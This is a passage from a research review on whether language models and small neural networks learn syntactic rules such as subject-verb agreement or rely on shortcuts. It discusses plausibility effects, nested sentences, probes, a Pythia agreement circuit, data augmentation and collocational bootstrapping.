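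odds of the correct reading = odds from structure × odds from plausibility.

Suppose plausibility favors one of two readings by 4 to 1. In a shallow sentence, structure might favor the correct reading by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 400 to 1 (nearly 100% accuracy) if the correct reading is the plausible one and 25 to 1 (96%) if it isn't. In a deep sentence, structure might favor the correct reading by only 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 8 to 1 (89%) if the correct reading is the plausible one and 1 to 2 (33%) if it isn't. The accuracy gap grows from about 4 points to 56, even though plausibility has the same weight at both depths.

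A model could rely on plausibility to the same degree at every depth and still show a widening gap if it gets worse at parsing the structure as depth increases. The widening gap therefore doesn't show that the model switches from parsing to guessing. The models scored 96% on implausible sentences at depth 1, so they can use structure even when it conflicts with a familiar pairing.

The gap still reveals a weakness. These sentences are unambiguous, and a transformer can access every word without having to remember the nouns as a human listener does, so a reliable parser would not need plausibility. Claude's results suggest that the weakness lies in applying the rule. With reasoning switched on, Claude answered 94.6% of the easy questions at depth 6 correctly for plausible sentences and 91.9% for implausible ones, compared with 80.9% and 43.0% without it. Like BERT on the subject-object swaps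 in HANS, it seems to have had what it needed but not used it. This doesn't hold for every model, since DeepSeek's reasoning version still had a gap of about 21 points at that depth.

When a sentence is ambiguous, it is right to use plausibility to interpret it. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) studied Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." In the Turkish sentence, either person could have run away, but a model is more likely than a bodyguard to run from reporters. Constraint-based accounts of human reading hold that people weigh such knowledge together with grammar from the start. When Karakaş asked 86 Turkish speakers who had done the action in sentences of this kind, plausibility had a large effect on their answers. Three language models showed weak, unstable or reversed effects.

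Those models may use plausibility too little where grammar leaves the choice open, while the ones in CenterBench use it where grammar already determines the answer. The comparison with people is loose, because the participants answered a question, whereas Karakaş compared the probabilities that the models gave to two continuations. The models were also modest in size. The largest had about 30 billion parameters and used only 3.3 billion of them for any one word. But a tester who counts every effect of plausibility as a defect would also fault human readers for using it sensibly.

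### Newer models on nested sentences

The models tested on CenterBench date from about 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the benchmark for later ones. The closest substitute is *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which tested 31 models. On sentences with two embedded clauses, such as *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*, GPT-5 answered 98% of questions correctly even at its low reasoning setting. People answered 32.3% correctly, but they saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, so they could do better with the sentence on paper.

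Amouyal and colleagues did not make implausible versions of these sentences, so the 98% cannot show whether there is a plausibility gap. But it suggests that two levels of nesting are now too easy for a strong model. Anyone rerunning CenterBench would probably have to look for the gap at greater depths.

In two of their other structures, the plausible meaning does conflict with the grammar. Taken literally, *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored* means that one can ignore any head injury, however trivial. Most people take it to mean the opposite, which is more sensible. Only 28% of human answers matched the literal meaning, compared with 83% of GPT-5's. In *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the deer is the subject of *ran*, not the object of *hunted*. Asked whether the man hunted the deer, people gave the expected "no" 13.3% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 32% of the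 time.

GPT-5's score on that structure rose by 55 points at the high reasoning setting, which fits the pattern in CenterBench. However, the question is a little unfair. Someone who parsed the sentence perfectly could still answer "yes," because the sentence doesn't state what the man was hunting and a deer is a good guess.

### Teaching a model two nouns with pictures

Nested sentences still consist of words that appeared many times in the model's training data. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra avoided this by adding two new nouns, *wug* and *wugs*, to models that had already been trained. They used the two- and four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts pictures as well as text. Each noun was entered as a single unit, so the models had no access to the *s* or to the fact that one word contained the other.

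Studdiford and Misra represented each of the two new nouns with one vector. They initialized both vectors with random values centered on the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals. This average favored neither singular nor plural. They then trained only those two vectors.

Each training example paired a caption with a picture of one or two invented creatures. The caption was *Look at the wug* for one creature and *Look at the wugs* for two. All 15 pairs of captions were the same apart from the noun, and none had a verb or determiner that showed whether the noun was singular or plural. For comparison, other copies of the model learned the nouns without pictures, from phrases like *several wugs* and *the wug was climbing*.

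The test sentences had up to three attractors between the new noun and the verb, as in *The tiny wug near the cars* followed by *jumps* or *jump*. There were 700 pairs of sentences for each number of attractors, and Studdiford and Misra repeated the training from 50 random starting points. Both models stayed above the 50% chance level for every number of attractors, whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from text. Accuracy fell as attractors were added and was clearly lower than for real nouns. The smaller model averaged 74.4% after learning from pictures. It scored 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs on a white background.

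The picture result must come from the pictures, because text co-occurrence can't explain it. Both nouns were new to the model and appeared with exactly the same words in the captions. From the captions alone, the model would have no basis for treating them differently, and any accidental preference from the random starting values should cancel out over 50 runs.

In these models, the vector that represents a word in the input also determines how readily the model predicts that word, which suggests how the model got from there to the verb. Given an image of two creatures and the words *Look at the*, the model presumably predicts a plural noun. Training it to predict *wugs* there would pull the new vector toward those of known plurals, so the model would also treat *wugs* as plural when the word appears in the input.

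The vectors did move that way. Studdiford and Misra averaged the vectors of 500 singular nouns and of their plurals, and took the direction from the plural average to the singular one. The position of a new noun's vector e along this direction is

e · (v_singular − v_plural) / ‖v_singular − v_plural‖.

Training with pictures moved *wug* by 0.164 toward the singular side and *wugs* by 0.118 toward the plural side. Training with text moved them by 0.088 and 0.051. Accuracy on existing nouns can't show whether a model has a general representation of number, because the model could have stored the right verbs separately for each noun. It needs such a representation to choose the right verb for a new noun, and here that representation seems to be a region of vectors shared by plural nouns.

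The model must still have learned from text that plural nouns go with *jump* and singular ones with *jumps*. It may well have built the category from co-occurrence, an idea that Hobbs and McCoy pursue with training data. The result also concerns only lexical shortcuts, since the first-noun shortcut still works on every test sentence. The explanation above depends on the model using one vector for input and output, which many models don't do.

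Language models don't always treat new words as speakers would. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested models on both invented and familiar English words. Larger models recognized when the grammar around a new word stretched its meaning, as *drank* does to *bottle* in *I drank the bottle*. But English speakers avoid *the asleep cat*, apparently because they only ever hear *the cat is asleep*, and they extend this to invented adjectives of the same type. Even the largest models did not extend it. So one success with an invented noun shows that number agreement generalizes, but other patterns need their own tests.

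### Looking for sentence structure in the activations

All these tests look at what a model puts out. Researchers can also examine its activations, the values that it computes for each word on the way to an answer. A structural probe is a simple function that tries to read the grammatical links between words from those values. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words of a sentence, the probe learns a matrix B such that

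‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the dependency tree. A standard algorithm then connects the words by the shortest available links, and this gives the probe's guess at the tree.

Such probes do well on ordinary text, where most linked words are neighbors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) suspected that averages over such text were hiding weaknesses, as they do for agreement. They trained probes on activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT, using English text with the links marked by hand, and tested them on 80,000 sentences generated from grammars, with up to three prepositional phrases or nested clauses.

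The probes also made nearest-noun errors. In sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, they tended to link the verb to both nouns, and they produced more wrong trees than right ones. Even without a second noun, putting adverbs between the subject and the verb lowered accuracy, by about 40 points when three words separated them.

Word predictability made almost no difference. This is some evidence that a model's syntax is not just a memory of familiar phrases, but predictability is a rough stand-in for noun-verb pairing, since a word can be surprising for many other reasons. Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite earlier work by Maudslay and Cotterell in which probes failed to generalize to nonsense sentences.

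When a probe fails, the cause is hard to identify. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that their training text was full of links between adjacent words, so the probe itself may have learned to favor short distances. The model may also store structure in a form that a linear function can't read, or may not store it fully. One result suggests that the probe and the model's choice of verb don't depend on quite the same thing. The probe did worse when the nearby noun had the same number as the subject, whereas language models choose the right verb more confidently in that case.

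Even a perfect probe would show only that the links are present in the activations, which accuracy on agreement can't show. The model might never use them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verb changes too.

### Tracing agreement through a Pythia model

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues searched Pythia for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. In the one-billion-parameter version, they found a circuit of 18 neurons and a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one.

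Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The attention head carries the result to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of forms like *is* and *are* there. Five of the eight work against agreement, and switching those five off makes the model's preference for the right verb about 25% stronger.

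To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues ran the model on pairs such as *The guard near the doctors* and *The guards near the doctors*. They copied the circuit's activations from one run into the other and left the rest of the model alone. Let G be the average of log(P(original verb form) / P(other form)). On the original sentence G was 3.48, so the right form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the partner sentence it was −3.48. After the transplant it was −2.29, which means that the model now preferred the partner's verb by about 10 to 1. The circuit's share of the full change is

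(3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 83%.

Yao and colleagues had found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase and 16 subject nouns. They then repeated the transplant on other sentences:

| Sentences | Share of the change |
|---|---|
| *The guard near the doctors* (original type) | 83% |
| *The guard that liked the doctor* | 89% |
| *The guard that the doctor liked* | 80% |
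| *The guard* | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Original type with new subjects | 82% |
| Original type with new verbs | 85% |
| *At the office, the guard near the doctors* | 85% |
| *The guard near the doctors often* | 42% |

The same few components therefore control agreement in several structures, even with words that were not used to find them. High accuracy on each row would not have shown this, because a model could handle each structure differently.

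These results are also evidence against the position shortcuts. In the sentences that start with *At the office*, the first noun is always singular, yet the model on average preferred a plural verb when the subject was plural. A model that copied the number of the first noun couldn't do that. Copying the number of the nearest noun couldn't explain the results either, since that noun stayed the same within each pair while the verb changed with the subject.

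Word pairings can have little influence on the verb through this circuit either. Yao and colleagues found that almost all of the attention head's effect passes through a single dimension of its output. One value can encode whether the subject is plural, but it can hardly also encode whether the subject is a baker or a singer. Pairings could still influence the verb by other routes, because the circuit accounts for only about four fifths of the change.

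The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb. After *The guard near the doctors often*, the model still scored the right verb well above the wrong one, but the circuit explained only 42% of the change. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons near the output may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. Other components evidently take over, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the circuit's failure.

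Accuracy can hide changes during training too. The model passed 99.0% of the items after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. About 555 neurons at the subject were needed to account for half the effect at that point, but only about 31 by the end. The main attention head also changed. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the leading head ended up in a different place nearly every time, so the details of one model's circuit don't carry over to another.

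The account also doesn't explain how the attention head identifies which noun is the subject, only how the subject's number reaches the verb.

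## Changing the training data: constructed sentences and the variety of word pairings

Testers normally keep generated sentences out of the training data, since a network trained on them may pass the test without having learned anything general. But if a network relies on shortcuts because they rarely fail in ordinary text, training it on sentences where they do fail might correct this reliance. Such training also helps to diagnose a failure, because a network whose design discards the necessary information won't improve.

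In a test, every noun should be equally likely to be the subject, so that no word gives the answer away. The same balance can be a problem in training sentences, because a network that hasn't yet learned what a subject is may need those clues.

### Five hundred extra sentences

In their second experiment, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the four networks they had trained on Wikipedia, training each a little further with one pass through an augmentation set of 500 constructed sentences. These sentences came from the same grammar as the test sentences, but with different probabilities for noun phrases. The chance of adding an adjective rose from 0.1 to 0.69, while the chance of adding a prepositional phrase fell from 0.1 to 0.04 and the chance of a bare noun fell from 0.8 to 0.27.

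With these numbers, each noun has about 2.6 adjectives on average (0.69/0.27), and the average sentence has about 12 words, twice as many as in the test. A typical one would be *The sad big green fern hates the happy evil singer*. Attractors are rare. About 13% of subjects contain a prepositional phrase, and half of those have an attractor right before the verb, which makes about 32 sentences out of 500. (It would be about 46 if a third of the sentences contain a prepositional phrase, as Lepori and colleagues state.)

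The scores before and after fine-tuning are averages over three runs. None of the constructed sentences in the second test occurred in the augmentation set.

| Test set | BiLSTM | Dependency | Constituency | Head-lexicalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, no attractors | 96.4% → 88.8% | 95.5% → 94.9% | 97.3% → 98.1% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| One attractor | 74.6% → 76.6% | 91.9% → 90.8% | 91.3% → 93.2% | 88.7% → 92.8% |
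| Two | 59.7% → 78.5% | 89.7% → 87.9% | 87.1% → 88.1% | 82.0% → 87.6% |
| Three | 48.4% → 80.1% | 87.6% → 85.2% | 83.7% → 83.5% | 77.0% → 83.3% |
| Four | 41.0% → 81.1% | 87.0% → 85.9% | 80.8% → 78.4% | 73.1% → 79.4% |
| Constructed | 96.0% → 95.3% | 73.8% → 75.8% | 97.6% → 99.7% | 97.3% → 99.8% |

As expected from its design, the Dependency LSTM stayed at 75%, the score achievable by guessing without using word order. After training on the same 500 examples, the two constituency networks got nearly every constructed sentence right, so the examples contained enough information to learn the task.

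The head-lexicalized network gained four to six points on sentences with attractors and then performed about as well as the Constituency LSTM. This supports the suspicion that the Wikipedia training data had too few sentences for the network to learn how to use the heads.

The BiLSTM changed most. Its accuracy nearly doubled on sentences with four attractors but fell by almost eight points on sentences with none. Because most sentences have no attractor, fine-tuning made the model worse overall. In 1,000 ordinary sentences, about 60 of which have attractors, it would get about 51 wrong before fine-tuning and about 119 afterwards. It would make about four fewer errors on the sentences with attractors and 71 more on the others.

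Lepori and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the BiLSTM rely less on shortcuts, which lowers its accuracy on simple sentences where the shortcuts are right. That may be so, but the BiLSTM must have replaced them with something less reliable than the agreement rule, because the rule is also right on those sentences and would not have lowered accuracy.

### Structure or the first noun?

One candidate is the first-noun shortcut, which works on every sentence in the augmentation set and on about 80% of Wikipedia sentences with several attractors. The fine-tuned BiLSTM scored 78.5%, 80.1% and 81.1% on Wikipedia sentences with two, three and four attractors.

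The BiLSTM made fewer errors with four attractors than with one, which is also suspicious. A network that tracked the head of the subject imperfectly should make more, as the other three networks do. The set with four attractors has only 556 sentences, so its score could be off by about three points, but the difference between 76.6% and 81.1% is larger than that.

A preference for the first noun could also explain the loss on sentences without attractors. *In most years the team wins* has no attractor, because nothing comes between *team* and *wins*, but its first noun is plural.

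A network that always followed the first noun would score 100% on the constructed sentences, and so would one that had learned the agreement rule. The BiLSTM scored 95.3%, which suggests that it followed neither rule consistently. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning only shifted it towards earlier nouns.

This would be easy to check with the public data. If the fine-tuned network's errors on sentences without attractors occur mostly when the first noun and the subject differ in number, the network learned a position rule. A better augmentation set would include sentences like *Near the teachers the fern hates the singer*, where that rule gives the wrong verb form.

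Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in reading comprehension. In one difficult version of a question-answering test, each passage ends with an added sentence designed to mislead the system. Training on 400 such passages closed more than 60% of the gap between the system's scores on the two tests, but its score on the original test fell by 7%. The system had probably learned to exploit the fact that the misleading sentence always came last.

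It is also unclear whether constructed sentences are necessary. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network without built-in structure is unlikely to learn from natural text what their trees provide. But Kuncoro and colleagues trained LSTM language models on about 142,000 sentences from the same Wikipedia corpus. The best of these models got 86.2% right with four attractors and 98.7% with none, beating the fine-tuned BiLSTM in both cases.

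Model size accounted for much of the difference. Kuncoro and colleagues' model got 86.2% of sentences with four attractors right when it had 350 units, but only 65.4% when it had 50. On sentences without attractors, the two sizes were only about one percentage point apart. Lepori and colleagues judged from high overall accuracy that their 100-unit networks were not limited by size, but overall accuracy would hardly reveal such a limit. The comparison between the two studies is loose, though, because a language model learns from every word of a sentence, while Lepori and colleagues' classifiers learned from one label.

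### What a few counterexamples can teach

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) had already had some success with this kind of training in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They trained BERT on extra examples made by swapping the subject and object of real sentences, and tested it on HANS, the inference test in which BERT had failed on such swaps. In one example, *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* does not imply *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*.

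Adding 1,215 constructed sentence pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 84%. BERT also improved on structures the added pairs didn't target, such as prepositional phrases (from 41% to 89%) and relative clauses (from 33% to 83%).

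Min and colleagues therefore argue that BERT already represented much of the necessary syntax and only lacked examples showing that it matters for inference. Improvement on the trained structure alone would be weaker evidence, because it could come from memorizing a pattern. Shuffling the words of training pairs and giving them random labels did not help, so the examples had to be syntactically informative.

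Changing the training data only partly fixed the problem. BERT got only 13% of the passive sentences right, so it may have lacked the knowledge of syntax it needed for them. It also did worse on pairs where relying on shared words gives the right answer, such as *The tourists by the actor called the authors*, which implies *The tourists called the authors*.

A small number of counterexamples can also teach a new shortcut. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained an LSTM to recognize whether a sequence of ten numbers had a certain property, such as starting and ending with the same number. In the original 200,000 training examples, every sequence with the property contained a 2 and no other sequence did, so the network could look for a 2 and ignore the property.

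Jha and colleagues then added sequences that had the property but no 2. With up to about 2,000 of these, or 1% of the training data, the network seemed to learn only that sequences without a 2 could be acceptable, and it accepted more of them whether or not they had the property. Accuracy rose on every kind of sequence only when they added more. A tester who looked only at the added kind would have seen steady improvement from the start.

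When the property was hard to detect, the network could also stop relying on the 2 without learning the property. This may explain why so few examples were enough for BERT, which had already learned a good deal of syntax from ordinary text. The BiLSTM had only pretrained word vectors and 81,300 labeled sentences. Its 500 extra sentences equaled 0.6% of that number, but it was trained on them after the main training instead of during it, so the 1% figure doesn't directly apply.

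### Word pairings as a clue to the subject

Word co-occurrence can let a network choose the right verb without finding the subject. Hobbs and McCoy propose that it can also help a network learn what a subject is. They call this collocational bootstrapping.

In *the dog on the couch barks*, both nouns are singular, so the sentence fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. But *dog* occurs with *barks* much more often than *couch* does, which suggests that *barks* belongs with *dog*. From many such sentences, a learner could learn where the matching noun stands in a sentence, then apply this to nouns and verbs it has never encountered together.

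To test the idea, Hobbs and McCoy needed training sentences in which nothing else favored the right rule. They generated 12,000 different sentences for each training run and used 80% of them for training. Each sentence had a subject and a verb but no object, and could have a prepositional phrase before the subject, after it or in both places. The nouns in a sentence were either all singular or all plural, as in *by the dancers the singers sing*, so no sentence showed whether the verb agrees with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun.

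Each verb took its subjects from 30 of the 40 nouns and never occurred with the other ten. The program chose a subject with probability proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the noun's rank for that verb, from 1 to 30. It chose the nouns in prepositional phrases evenly from the same 30. The exponent α sets how predictable the pairings are:

| α | Share of a verb's most common subject | Share of its three most common subjects |
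|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| Infinite | 100% | only one subject |

When a sentence contains the nouns ranked first and tenth for its verb, the odds that the top-ranked noun is the subject are 10^α to 1, because the program is equally likely to choose any noun for the prepositional phrase. The odds are even when α is 0, about 25 to 1 when α is 1.4, and 1,000 to 1 when α is 3.

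Hobbs and McCoy used small transformers with two layers and about 1.6 million parameters. They trained ten networks for each value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and ten more for infinite α, for a total of 320.

### What the networks learned

Every test sentence has a prepositional phrase on each side of the subject. In one example, a network should assign a higher probability to *By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts* than to the same sentence with *hunt*. The subject, *driver*, is singular, but the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, so a network that always made the verb agree with either of those nouns would score zero.

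The tests vary whether the other nouns match the subject in number and whether the verb has occurred with the sentence's nouns in training. There are 1,000 pairs for each combination:

| Nouns with this verb | Number of the other nouns | Low α | α near 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Same as the subject | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| New | Same as the subject | High | High, starting to fall | Lower |
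| Familiar | Different | Poor | High | Near 100% |
| New | Different | Poor | Nearly perfect | Poor |

With even pairings, the networks could apply what they had learned to new nouns, but they failed when other nouns in the sentence differed in number from the subject. All the nouns behaved much alike, so they were easy to group into singular and plural, but nothing in the training sentences indicated which noun the verb belonged with.

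When each verb nearly always had the same subject in training, the networks had the opposite problem. They could ignore the other nouns, even ones with the wrong number, as long as the subject was a familiar one for that verb, but they did badly with new pairings. They had learned which particular words go together instead of a rule for all singular and plural nouns.

Near α = 1.4, the networks did well on all the tests. The training data paired each verb with its most frequent subjects often enough to show which noun mattered, and with other subjects often enough to show that the rule was general. Only α differed between the settings, so this is good evidence that word pairings can affect which rule a network learns.

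It is less certain that the rule was agreement with the subject in general. All the test sentences have the same layout, so a rule that picked the second of three nouns would also pass. Adding sentences like *the singer by the dancers sings*, which have a different layout and nouns that differ in number, would help distinguish the two rules.

### The match with speech to children

Hobbs and McCoy then estimated α for the English that children hear. They took 4.7 million utterances addressed to children up to the age of eight from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. A parser found 2.8 million subject-verb pairs in these utterances. For each of the 100 most common verbs, they ranked the subjects by frequency. They then averaged the subjects' shares at each rank across the verbs and looked for the α that fitted best.

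The result was 1.43, almost the same as the best value for the networks. By age, it ranged from 1.46 for children in their first year to 1.23 for six-year-olds.

Hobbs and McCoy warn against reading too much into the match. Their artificial sentences have a tiny vocabulary and probably too many prepositional phrases before the verb. Real speech contains some sentences that directly favor the right rule, agreement errors that favor the wrong one, and many verb forms that don't mark number at all. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about. Above all, a simulation can show that a way of learning would work, but not that children use it. Children and networks trained on speech to children both make errors after attractors, so a favorable α is evidently not enough to prevent them.

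Another reason for caution is that α doesn't measure quite the same thing in the two cases. In the artificial data, each verb has a different favorite subject, so a high α means that the noun and the verb help predict each other. The CHILDES figure measures only how unequal the frequencies of a verb's subjects are, regardless of what those subjects are. If *you* were the most common subject of every verb, α could be high even though the subject gave no information about the verb.

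Hobbs and McCoy don't mention leaving out pronouns, and *you* is probably a very common subject in speech to children. One could shuffle the subjects among the verbs and fit α again. If α stayed near 1.4, the original figure would not be evidence of informative pairings.

### Other features of the training data

Besides uneven pairings, building trees into a network can also lead it to prefer the structural rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained several kinds of networks on sentences that fit both a structural rule and one based on word order. Only networks with built-in trees consistently favored the structural rule, and the paper suggests that humanlike generalization requires such trees. Later results with ordinary transformers make that claim look too strong, since the right training data can have a similar effect.

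Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used one of the same tasks, in which a model rewrites a sentence in the present tense. For example, it has to turn *My zebra behind the peacock smiled* into *My zebra behind the peacock smiles*. In training, the noun between the subject and the verb always matched the subject in number (singular or plural). They varied the share of sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in *The keys that unlock the cabinets are here*, and trained 50 networks on each mixture.

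When only 5% of the sentences had a relative clause, most networks scored below chance on sentences with a prepositional phrase whose noun differed in number from the subject. They had evidently learned to follow the nearest noun. As the share rose towards 50%, most networks got both types of sentence right. Qin and colleagues think relative clauses help because a model has to keep track of two verbs and their subjects, which is easier with a tree than with word order.

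This helps to interpret the failures that Hobbs and McCoy found with even pairings. Their networks trained for only 1,200 steps, and transformers sometimes switch to a structural rule much later. But Qin and colleagues trained theirs for 300,000 steps, and most still followed the nearest noun when relative clauses were rare. So longer training would probably not have been enough, but adding relative clauses might have been.

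The number of different sentence structures matters too. Qin and colleagues studied a related task, turning statements into questions, and varied the number of different syntax trees in the extra training sentences. With fewer than five trees, the networks handled only the structures they had trained on. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on a general rule. Between five and 50, their behavior was unstable during training and differed from run to run.

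Predictable words can also be harmful, depending on what they predict. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to continue simple patterns. For example, *cat dog dog sun moon* should be followed by *moon*, and *cat dog cat sun moon* by *sun*. In one version, half of the words appeared only in the first role and the other half only in the second. The last word of the complete example was then enough to identify the pattern, so a model didn't need to compare it with the others.

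Models with a vocabulary of 100 words learned this shortcut and failed when the test reversed the words' roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed, presumably because comparing words is easier than memorizing the roles of thousands of them.

A word tied to one role is informative by itself, like the animacy cue, whereas a noun in Hobbs and McCoy's data is informative only in combination with a verb. Natural text contains both kinds of regularity. The first makes it unnecessary to find the subject, while the second may help a network find it.

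### Even pairings for testing, uneven ones for training

The even word pairings in Lepori and colleagues' grammar are right for a test, but in training data they can remove the only clue to which noun the verb belongs with. They should do little harm if the augmentation set has plenty of attractors and some nouns before the subject, because those sentences would show directly that neither the nearest noun nor the first noun is reliably the subject.

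Networks can also learn word order from sentences with evenly chosen words. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which two kinds of words, A and B, formed the sequences BAA and ABA. A third kind occurred only near BAA and a fourth only near ABA. Both sequences contain the same kinds of words, so only their order distinguishes them. A transformer separated A from B after about 4,000 training steps, but needed about 39,000 to separate the third and fourth kinds, which it had to do from order alone.

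The frequency of individual words seems to matter less than how words combine. Veitsman and colleagues found no difference between equal and Zipfian word frequencies in artificial training text, and suggest that a model quickly learns these frequencies from natural text anyway. They didn't vary word pairings, so their result doesn't apply to them. The artificial text helped the models predict natural language but did not clearly improve their scores on grammar tests.

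A designer who makes the word pairings uneven should still use the singular and plural forms of each verb about equally often, because Wei and colleagues found errors with verbs that appeared much more often in one form than in the other.

Uneven pairings in training also require more care in testing. With α = 3, Hobbs and McCoy's networks got nearly every familiar pairing right, even when both of the other nouns had the wrong number. Testing only on those sentences would have suggested that the networks had learned the agreement rule. Their failure showed up only because the program had withheld ten nouns from each verb during training.
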